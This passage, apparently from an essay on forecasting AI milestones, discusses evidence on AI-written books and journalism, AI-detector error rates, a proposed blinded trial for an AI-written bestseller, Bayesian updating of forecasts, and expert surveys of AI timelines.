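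Genre choice probably explains part of the gap. The Week describes AI writing as most common in popular genres such as romance, but romance had one of the lowest shares in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, and travel had the highest.

On average, people read AI books less. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that an AI book gets 61% fewer ratings than a comparable human one. But most of that gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Among authors already publishing before 2023, the less successful ones were more likely to adopt AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, only 35 to 40% of the gap remained, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The average AI book is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled author can produce with AI, and it doesn't show what a system can write alone.

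Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with more than 25% AI text rose from almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. One of these novels sold 80,431 copies. None of the books in the sample disclosed whether it contained AI text. If the AI detection is accurate, readers have bought undisclosed AI fiction on a large scale, though nobody knows how much of it a person planned, selected or rewrote.

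"Quality" in these studies means popularity. Reimers and Waldfogel define it as whatever induces people to buy a book. A later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), replaces "quality" with "usage" in its title. A trade-magazine editor who needs accurate reports can't learn much from either measure.

### Newsrooms and error rates

Journalists report using AI mostly for tasks that support their writing. In a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists by the public relations company Cision, 21% said they didn't use AI, down from 33% a year earlier (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcribing or summarising interviews (41%).

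Abramo concludes that humans still produce the story itself, but he gives no figure for drafting, so the survey can't show how many journalists publish sentences that AI wrote. Some who do may not admit it. It would be more useful to ask journalists whether AI wrote any sentence in their last published article, though even honest answers wouldn't show how many AI drafts they had thrown away.

There is much less evidence about errors. Steven Rosenbaum used AI tools to research and organise *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The New York Times found numerous fabricated and misattributed quotations in it, according to The Week. One book isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Rosenbaum says he didn't use AI to draft it.

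To estimate a correction rate for AI-drafted articles, a newsroom would have to record which articles AI drafted and compare their corrections per 100 articles with those for human-drafted articles. No newsroom seems to have published such a comparison. The comparison would also count only errors that survived editing and someone later noticed. To test the sample milestone, the newsroom would have to check the drafts before an editor corrected them.

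### When detectors are wrong

According to The Week, the AI-detection company GPTZero claims 99% accuracy, and its competitor Pangram claims to flag only one human text in 10,000. The difference matters a lot when humans wrote most of the manuscripts. Suppose a literary agent scans 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 50. A detector that is right 99% of the time on both kinds would flag about 50 AI manuscripts and 9 or 10 human ones, so about one flag in six would be false. At Pangram's claimed rate, the agent would expect about one false flag in every ten such batches.

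Some authors have good reason to distrust AI detectors. Antonio Bricio ran his science-fiction manuscript through Originality.ai, which reported with 100% confidence that he had used AI. After he deleted a few sentences, it rated the manuscript 100% human. Another detector labelled the thriller writer Andrea Bartz's prose 82% AI-generated.

Pangram's record looks better. Reimers and Waldfogel, who thank the company for supporting their use of its detector, cite a comparison that found the detector nearly perfect on medium and long texts. Pangram has also offered a cash bounty for human writing that it wrongly flags. Mintz (2026), in *AI detectors become must-have software for anyone working in journalism*, reports the company's claim that it has found only one such error, on a poem that repeats a six-word line 4,000 times. The bounty is weaker evidence than it sounds, because entrants must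 prove they wrote the text themselves, which accused authors have found hard to do.

Detectors also miss AI text. In the 2025 experiment on imitating famous authors, software missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models. Alexandre Gefen, a researcher at France's national research centre, says that a person can "humanise" machine text within minutes, according to Tahiti Infos' *Avec l'affaire Orélien, l'édition française face à sa première crise* (2026). Authors who do this are probably also more likely to get their books accepted. If so, detectors miss the accepted AI-written books that a forecaster would most like to count.

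### What one accepted text is worth

The public learns that a book was written by AI only if somebody suspects it. Counts of known cases therefore omit the AI-written texts that nobody suspects and the AI-written manuscripts that editors reject. A forecaster would need both numbers to estimate a success rate.

If people submit 500 AI-written novels to publishers, publishers will almost certainly accept at least one, whether each has a 1% or a 95% chance of acceptance. One accepted novel therefore barely helps to determine which chance is correct. Even if AI wrote every word of Falade's manuscript, the fourteen bids would show that AI can write a novel publishers want, but would be very little help in predicting whether they will want the next one.

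Human editing makes even the successes hard to interpret. Ballard describes an AI-assisted edit of a human draft, which would mix human and AI writing differently from a generated draft that a person rewrote. A forecaster would learn different things from the two cases, but a detector's percentage can't reliably distinguish them.

Authors also struggle to prove afterwards how they worked. Boréal received Orélien's manuscript in September 2025 and couldn't verify anything before then. Orélien began compiling a record of his work but later gave up, according to Global News' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations*. In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens denied using AI to write her novel *Wild Horse Country*. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she has drafts, research and handwritten notes to support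 her. Her agent had seen eleven drafts and a notebook and still thought there was significant doubt about the book, according to a letter that Schmidt reposted. Old drafts are weaker proof than they used to be because AI can write them too.

Sales are another poor measure of writing ability because they depend on marketing, price, the author's existing readers and possibly what readers think of AI. It is unclear whether opinions of AI affected sales in Orélien's case. Boréal said that sales slowed after the accusations, while the bookstore chain Renaud-Bray saw no significant change. In mid-October, 1,713 people were waiting to borrow the digital edition from Quebec's national library, some of them perhaps because of the scandal.

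Competitions that openly allow AI avoid the problem of concealed AI use. Three French entrepreneurs have announced the Prix Pascal, for unpublished fiction written jointly with AI, and planned to award it in mid-December 2026, according to News.at's *Verlag*. Because the entries are joint work, a good winner won't show what AI can write alone.

### The bestseller as a supervised trial

The earlier redraft of the bestseller milestone relied on a publisher or author admitting that AI wrote the book. The 2026 disputes show how much they have to lose by admitting it. A supervised trial doesn't need a confession:

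> The claim is true if at least two of 20 novels by one AI system pass the following test in a trial completed by 31 December 2028. The organiser fixes the system and 20 one-paragraph premises in advance. The system writes one novel of at least 50,000 words from each premise, on computers that log every prompt and output. Nobody edits the text or chooses between drafts. Five fiction editors read these novels and ten unreleased ones that publishers have bought as lead titles, the few books each season that they hope will become bestsellers. The editors do not know who wrote any of the novels or how many are by AI, and they may not use detectors. Before learning the authorship, each editor states in writing whether they would bid for each novel as a lead title. A novel passes if at least four editors would. The trial is void if fewer than five of the ten comparison novels pass.

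Requiring two passes guards against luck. Suppose each editor would wrongly bid for a weak novel one time in five. If the editors err independently, at least four of the five would bid for about one weak novel in 150. Among 20 weak novels, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 13%, but the chance of two or more is under 1%.

The ten comparison novels are included to show whether the editors' standard is realistic. If the editors reject most of these novels, which publishers have already bought, an AI novel's failure means little. The organiser can't be certain that people wrote all ten, but the AI novels don't have to beat them, so one secretly written by AI would do limited damage.

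The trial would be expensive, since five editors each reading 30 novels at ten hours per novel would spend about 1,500 hours. To keep the forecast from depending on whether anyone pays for it, the forecaster can ask for the probability that a system would pass if someone ran the trial in December 2028. This is close to the 2016 survey's question about feasibility, but nobody can score the answer if the trial never takes place.

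The new version measures editors' bids instead of whether a novel becomes a bestseller. Editors bid based on the sales they expect, and the books can still sell poorly. The trial also leaves out marketing, the author's reputation, and whether people would knowingly buy a novel written by AI. It excludes novels that people and AI write together, so systems could fail it in a year when several such books reach the New York Times list. Two passes in 20 would fall far short of the reliability the sample milestone requires.

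The old survey dates for a bestseller, which range from 2034 to 2059, can't be applied directly to the new question. The new question bans human help, which should make the event later, and drops the requirement that the book sell, which should make it earlier. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so experts would have to give new estimates.

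## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

The invented panel gave its dates in October 2026. By October 2027, probably no system will have passed the test, and new models and test scores will have come out. If the panel meets again then, it should revise its forecast to account for both the year that has passed and the new evidence, and it can calculate by how much.

### When time passes and nothing arrives

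Suppose a forecaster has a curve $F(t)$ and the milestone has not arrived after $s$ years. The chance that it arrives by a later year $t$ is then

$$\frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability the forecaster originally gave to the years between $s$ and $t$, and the denominator is the probability they originally gave to all the outcomes that are still possible.

The invented expert's log-normal curve has a median of 6 years and gives a 21% chance of a pass within three years. If there has been no pass by October 2029, the new median splits the remaining 79% in half. It falls where the original curve reaches 60.5% (21% plus 39.5%), about 7.5 years from October 2026. The median date therefore moves from October 2032 to spring 2034.

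The later date is consistent with the original forecast. The six-year median allowed for the milestone arriving in the first three years, which didn't happen. Similarly, a 60-year-old can expect to die at a greater age than a newborn can, according to the same life table. The expert's median remaining wait has still shortened, from 6 years to 4.5.

After that, the change in the remaining wait depends on the curve. The table shows the median remaining wait under each of the two curves fitted earlier to the expert's 10% and 50% dates.

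| Years without arrival | Log-normal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 4.5 years | 4.0 years |
| 6 | 4.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 5.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 18 | 6.6 years | 1.5 years |

An organiser who doesn't know which curve to fit can ask the expert, "If no system has passed by October 2036, how much longer would you expect to wait?" An answer of five years favours the log-normal, and two years favours the Weibull.

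A long wait also makes "never" more likely. The invented expert put 6% on arrival after October 2044 and 4% on "never". If no system has passed by then, only those two outcomes remain, and the probability of "never" rises from 4% to 40%.

A milestone's failure to arrive can change a pooled forecast much more than an individual one, because the delay is evidence about which expert was right. Experts A and B had median dates 2 and 20 years away, and averaging their probabilities gave a pooled median of 6.3 years. A gave a 90% chance of arrival within four years, and B gave almost none. If four years pass without arrival, A's share of the pool falls from 50% to about 9%, and the pooled median rises to nearly 19 years. An organiser who updated each expert's curve separately and then averaged them equally would ignore the evidence against A.

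### Updating on a test result

For other kinds of evidence, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the event being forecast and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

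A panelist gives the sample milestone a 30% chance of arriving by October 2029, which is odds of 3 to 7. In October 2027 a magazine runs an easier trial, and editors accept at least 80 of 100 AI-written reports. She thinks this result is three times as likely if the milestone is on course to arrive by 2029 than if it isn't, so she multiplies her odds by three, to 9 to 7, or about 56%.

The number 3 is her judgement, and it is much harder to make honestly once the result is known. People who have just seen an impressive score can easily persuade themselves that it proves their point, or that they had expected it all along. The organiser should therefore collect the likelihoods before the trial, with two questions for each possible result:

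> Suppose a system will pass the full test by October 2029. How likely is this result in October 2027? Now suppose no system will pass by October 2029. How likely is the same result in October 2027?

The panelist might answer as follows.

| Reports accepted in October 2027 | Likelihood if arrival is on course | Likelihood if it is not | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 60 | 10% | 45% | 9% |
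| 60 to 79 | 30% | 35% | 27% |
| 80 or more | 60% | 20% | 56% |

To fill in the whole table, she has to say what would lower her forecast as well as what would raise it. The table also shows that even an impressive-sounding score in the seventies would barely change her forecast.

The panel can use the same method to revise a whole distribution over dates if it gives a likelihood for each period in which the milestone might arrive. Its second-round forecast put 15% on arrival by October 2029, 47% on the following seven years, and 38% on later dates. Suppose the panelists agree that a result of 80 or more in 2027 has a likelihood of 60%, 30% and 10% in those three cases. Multiplying each probability by its likelihood, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives 33%, 53% and 14%. The pooled median moves from 7.5 years after October 2026 to about 4.7. This calculation crudely treats the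 likelihood as constant within each period, but the panel could use more periods.

Some much-discussed results have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. If both groups predict the same scores, the actual scores can't do much to settle which group is right. The groups may disagree mainly about what follows from a high score. For the sample milestone, the panel should look for results that Researcher 1 and Editor 1 would predict differently.

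### Counting the same progress twice

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes benchmark scores. Suppose five of them have improved, and the panelist considers each improvement three times as likely if the milestone is on course than if it is not. Multiplying all five ratios gives 243, which would raise her forecast from 30% to 99%. But one better model raised all five scores, so most of them add little evidence beyond the first.

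Bayes' rule still works if the forecaster judges each result given the ones before it. Suppose the first benchmark has raised her forecast to 56%. She might put the probability of the second improvement, given the first, at 90% if arrival is on course and 75% if it is not, because a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the other anyway. The second likelihood ratio is then 1.2 instead of 3, and her forecast rises to 61%. Treating the two results as independent would have given 79%.

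Updating on each benchmark score separately becomes tedious when there are more than a few, and people are unlikely to do it well. It is simpler to treat each model release as one piece of evidence and ask how likely the whole set of scores would be under each possible outcome. A trial in which working editors accept or reject reports should be considered separately, because a model can improve on every published benchmark and still invent sources.

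A company may also publish scores selectively, reporting the five that rose and leaving out three that did not. The relevant likelihood is then the chance of *hearing about* five good scores, which may be high whether or not reliable professional writing is close. The magazine can avoid this problem by announcing a trial in advance and promising to publish the result.

### Why a coherent forecaster can't plan to change her mind

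Before the 2027 trial, the panelist can calculate how her forecast might change. By her own figures, she has a 34.5% chance of moving to 9%, a 33.5% chance of moving to 27%, and a 32% chance of moving to 56%. The average of these forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 30%, her current forecast.

For a forecaster's answers to be coherent, her current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average is 40%, she already has reason to believe 40% and should say so now. A forecaster who is sure that the next few models will make her more optimistic either hasn't finished updating her forecast or hasn't considered how those models might disappoint her.

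The rule applies to the average revision, so the most likely direction of a revision can still be predictable. The panelist has a 68% chance of lowering her forecast after the trial, balanced by a smaller chance of a larger rise. Questions with a deadline work the same way. The invented expert gives a 72% chance that the milestone arrives by October 2036. If it has not arrived after three years, the forecast falls to 65%, and the expert can foresee in 2026 that this fall is likely. It is balanced by the 21% chance that the milestone arrives in those three years, which would raise the forecast to 100%. A steady decline as the deadline approaches is therefore not evidence of slow updating.

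Median dates don't have to follow the rule. The expert's median will move later in most futures just because time passes, as the first example showed.

Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule for probabilities into a test of how much a forecaster changes her mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. If the forecast starts at $p_0$ and ends at 0 or 1 when the question resolves, then for a coherent forecaster

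$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1 - p_0)$$

Because each change averages zero regardless of earlier changes, the expected sum of squared changes equals the expected square of the final forecast minus the square of the first. The final forecast is 0 or 1, so its square has the same expected value as the forecast itself, $p_0$. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore $p_0 - p_0^2$.

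Their example is a bet that two coin tosses will both come up heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50%, and the second toss moves it to 0% or 100%. The total movement is 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which is 0.25 times 0.75.

For a 30% forecast, the expected movement before the question resolves is 0.21, regardless of how much news arrives. The panel can also use this total to measure how informative a trial is. By the panelist's estimates, her expected movement from the 2027 trial is 0.038, so the trial should provide slightly less than a fifth of everything she will learn about whether the milestone arrives by October 2029.

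A single forecast rarely fails the test. By the simplest bound, a coherent forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 4.2, which would take more than fifty round trips between 30% and 50%. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter bounds, but they also show that no single forecast can be proved too steady. The test is useful when an organiser has many resolved questions and can compare total movement with the total expected. It requires probabilities for a fixed event. It can't be applied to a series of expected dates alone, because a coherent forecaster's expected date can move by any amount, depending on how uncertain she was.

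If the forecaster does state her uncertainty, a similar rule applies to her mean date. Its expected squared movement equals the expected fall in variance. The invented expert's curve has a mean of 8.7 years and a standard deviation of 9. A three-year revision of the mean, once squared, is only about a ninth of the variance, so it is quite an ordinary update. A panel that publishes only its median date can't be checked this way.

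### How people revise in practice

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, so this seems to be a stable habit. But prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

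Forecasts can move too much even when people don't overreact to important news. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzed forecasts by 515 people from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project on 481 questions. The typical person made two forecasts per question and moved 20 percentage points between them on average. Superforecasters made about five and moved an average of 11 points each time.

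Forecasters who revised often and in small steps were the most accurate. They scored 0.29 on a Brier scale from 0 to 2 (twice the scale used earlier), compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent changes. People who took small steps were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but improved more as the question went on. Forecasters who re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

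The evidence does not support asking panelists to make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while revisions 20 to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions. So people slightly under-reacted overall, even though their forecasts moved up and down too much.

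A third study suggests how both can be true. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. Suppose the panelist treats every piece of news as if its likelihood ratio were 3. A minor benchmark gain with a true ratio of 1.2 should move her from 30% to 34%, but she goes to 56%. A nearly decisive trial with a true ratio of 20 should move her from 30% to 90%, but she again goes to 56%. Her forecast would therefore move too much from week to week on minor news and too little after an occasional major result.

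Forecasters can also err by forgetting how much evidence their existing forecast already contains. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) models people who give their prior beliefs too little weight, so their forecasts follow the latest news instead of settling down. Such people can even become less confident after seeing evidence in favour. For example, someone at 90% (odds of 9 to 1) who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 should move to 93%, but if they first take the square root of their odds, they drop to 82%.

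These results support a routine in which the organiser shows each panelist their last forecast and the reasons for it before discussing any news, then asks for a likelihood ratio, and then for a new probability. Quarterly reviews are probably enough for a milestone years away, with an extra review after any trial or model release for which the panel agreed likelihoods in advance.

The evidence on how much to revise at a time comes from questions that stayed open for a median of 81 days, mostly about politics. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold where information arrives in a few large pieces, as it does in clinical drug trials. Forecasting AI progress looks somewhat similar. A forecaster may make only tiny revisions during months of minor announcements, but can be justified in moving from 30% to 56% in an afternoon after one supervised trial. Atanasov and colleagues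 also cite a business study in which experts who made small adjustments to a statistical forecast made it worse, while larger adjustments improved it. Panelists who start from an extrapolated test score should change it only for a substantial reason.

### Four surveys of human-level AI

The longest series of comparable dates forecast by experts comes from ESPAI's question about when AI will be able to do every task. The venues are the conferences and journals whose authors AI Impacts invited to take the survey.

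| Survey | 50% date | Wait | Venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 6 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 6 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2060. The discrepancy is trivial beside the 13-year drop that followed.

The passage of time can't explain the trend toward earlier dates, because a median forecast moves later as time passes without the milestone arriving. Between 2022 and 2023, this effect would have added less than half a year, assuming a log-normal distribution through the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates. The mix of question formats didn't cause the trend either. Respondents in 2023 who received fixed years, the format that produces later dates, put the 50% date 34 years away, compared with the 37 years Grace and colleagues calculate for both formats combined in 2022.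 Among those who received fixed probabilities, the change was too large to attribute to sampling error ($p = 0.0001$).

The waits for a 10% chance and a 50% chance also shrank by similar proportions, roughly two fifths each. The first fell from seven years to four and the second from 38 years to 24, although the 10% date moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date moved thirteen. Respondents seem to have shortened the whole schedule. Their forecasts for single tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

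Forecasts can change between surveys because people change their minds or because different people answer. Grace says the questions stayed almost identical, apart from minor edits to task descriptions and some additions. The 2023 survey did add four venues, but respondents from those venues held similar opinions to respondents from the original two, so the expansion is unlikely to have caused the 13-year drop.

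According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. If those researchers expect human-level AI sooner than academics do, their growing absence would push the survey's dates later, and opinion may have moved by more than the five years from 2047 to 2042. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, that surveys can over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Either bias would distort the dates, but it would distort the trend only if it changed from one survey to the next.

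The date has moved earlier three times in a row, but three moves are too few to justify subtracting another five years now. The first was only a year, and three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. A single surprise, such as the arrival of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, can also shift every forecast at once, even if nobody was slow to update. The series is compatible with researchers updating too slowly, but doesn't establish that they do. Someone who is convinced that the next survey will give 2037, and that its respondents will have good reasons, should already be using a date earlier than 2042.

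### Other general-AI dates

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' 50% date was 2047.

This date is eight years later than ESPAI's 2042, but the two surveys' definitions make it very doubtful that experts have become that much more pessimistic since late 2024. ESPAI's machines have to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. LEAP's AGI only has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects, so if the same people had answered both questions consistently,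 its date would probably have been earlier.

LEAP's 2050 date also assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The panelists' median probability for this was 80%. For an overall chance of 50%, the chance under that assumption must be 62.5% (50% divided by 0.8), which the forecasts reach around 2057. Majority agreement could also come years after the technology itself.

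Dates from individual forecasters need similar care. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers take for a prediction about that year. According to Epoch AI, his median for AGI was around 2031 at the time of a tweet it cites. A scenario can describe an early but plausible future even when its author's median is years later, so comparing the year in the title with his later medians would suggest a change in his forecast that never happened.

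The median forecast on Metaculus can move because new people join or because existing forecasters change their minds. The median for the question about an AI-generated bestseller was March 2029 with 98 forecasters and October 2029 with 99. One new forecaster is unlikely to have moved the median by seven months, so some of the others had probably revised their forecasts, but the two medians don't show how many did or why. A forecaster who wants to learn from changes in the median needs the individual forecast histories.

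LEAP provides better evidence of changed minds than ESPAI because it surveys many of the same people repeatedly. In 2025 and again in 2026, participants rated how large they expected AI's impact to be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered the question both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of the group moved by no more than one level, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that. The overall shift was therefore modest, with many individuals moving in each direction.

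### A forecast that nearly came true during the survey

Respondents to the same LEAP survey forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

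Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which matches the long-run trend since 2019. METR estimated a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would have put the record at about 11 hours by the end of the year. The median expert may have extrapolated the older trend or guessed that the record would roughly double.

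The result is some evidence that the panel's near-term forecasts are too cautious, but it is only one outcome, and a well-calibrated forecaster's median should be too low half the time. Records of this kind also jump when someone releases a model, so a jump in May might have been followed by little change in the autumn. A panelist should revise more if she had expected steady small gains than if she had expected one big release at an unknown date.

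The experts' longer forecast is harder to reconcile with the trend. They gave a 50% chance that an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting from 3.4 to eight hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so at the pace implied by their 2026 forecast it would happen in late 2027. Either they expected progress to slow to one doubling every two or three years, or they answered two related questions without comparing them. Superforecasters, who said 2028, were much more consistent. An organiser who notices such a gap should ask about it before the next model is released. If forecasters change their answers after the release, nobody will be able to tell whether they are responding to the new model or correcting an earlier mistake.

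The sample panel can separate the effect of membership changes from real changes in opinion by comparing forecasts from the same people. Suppose it meets again in October 2027 without Researcher 1, who has left. In 2026, all six panelists together gave a 62% chance of arrival by October 2036, and the other five alone gave 55%. If those five now give 60%, the published forecast has fallen by two percentage points, even though the remaining panelists have raised theirs by five.
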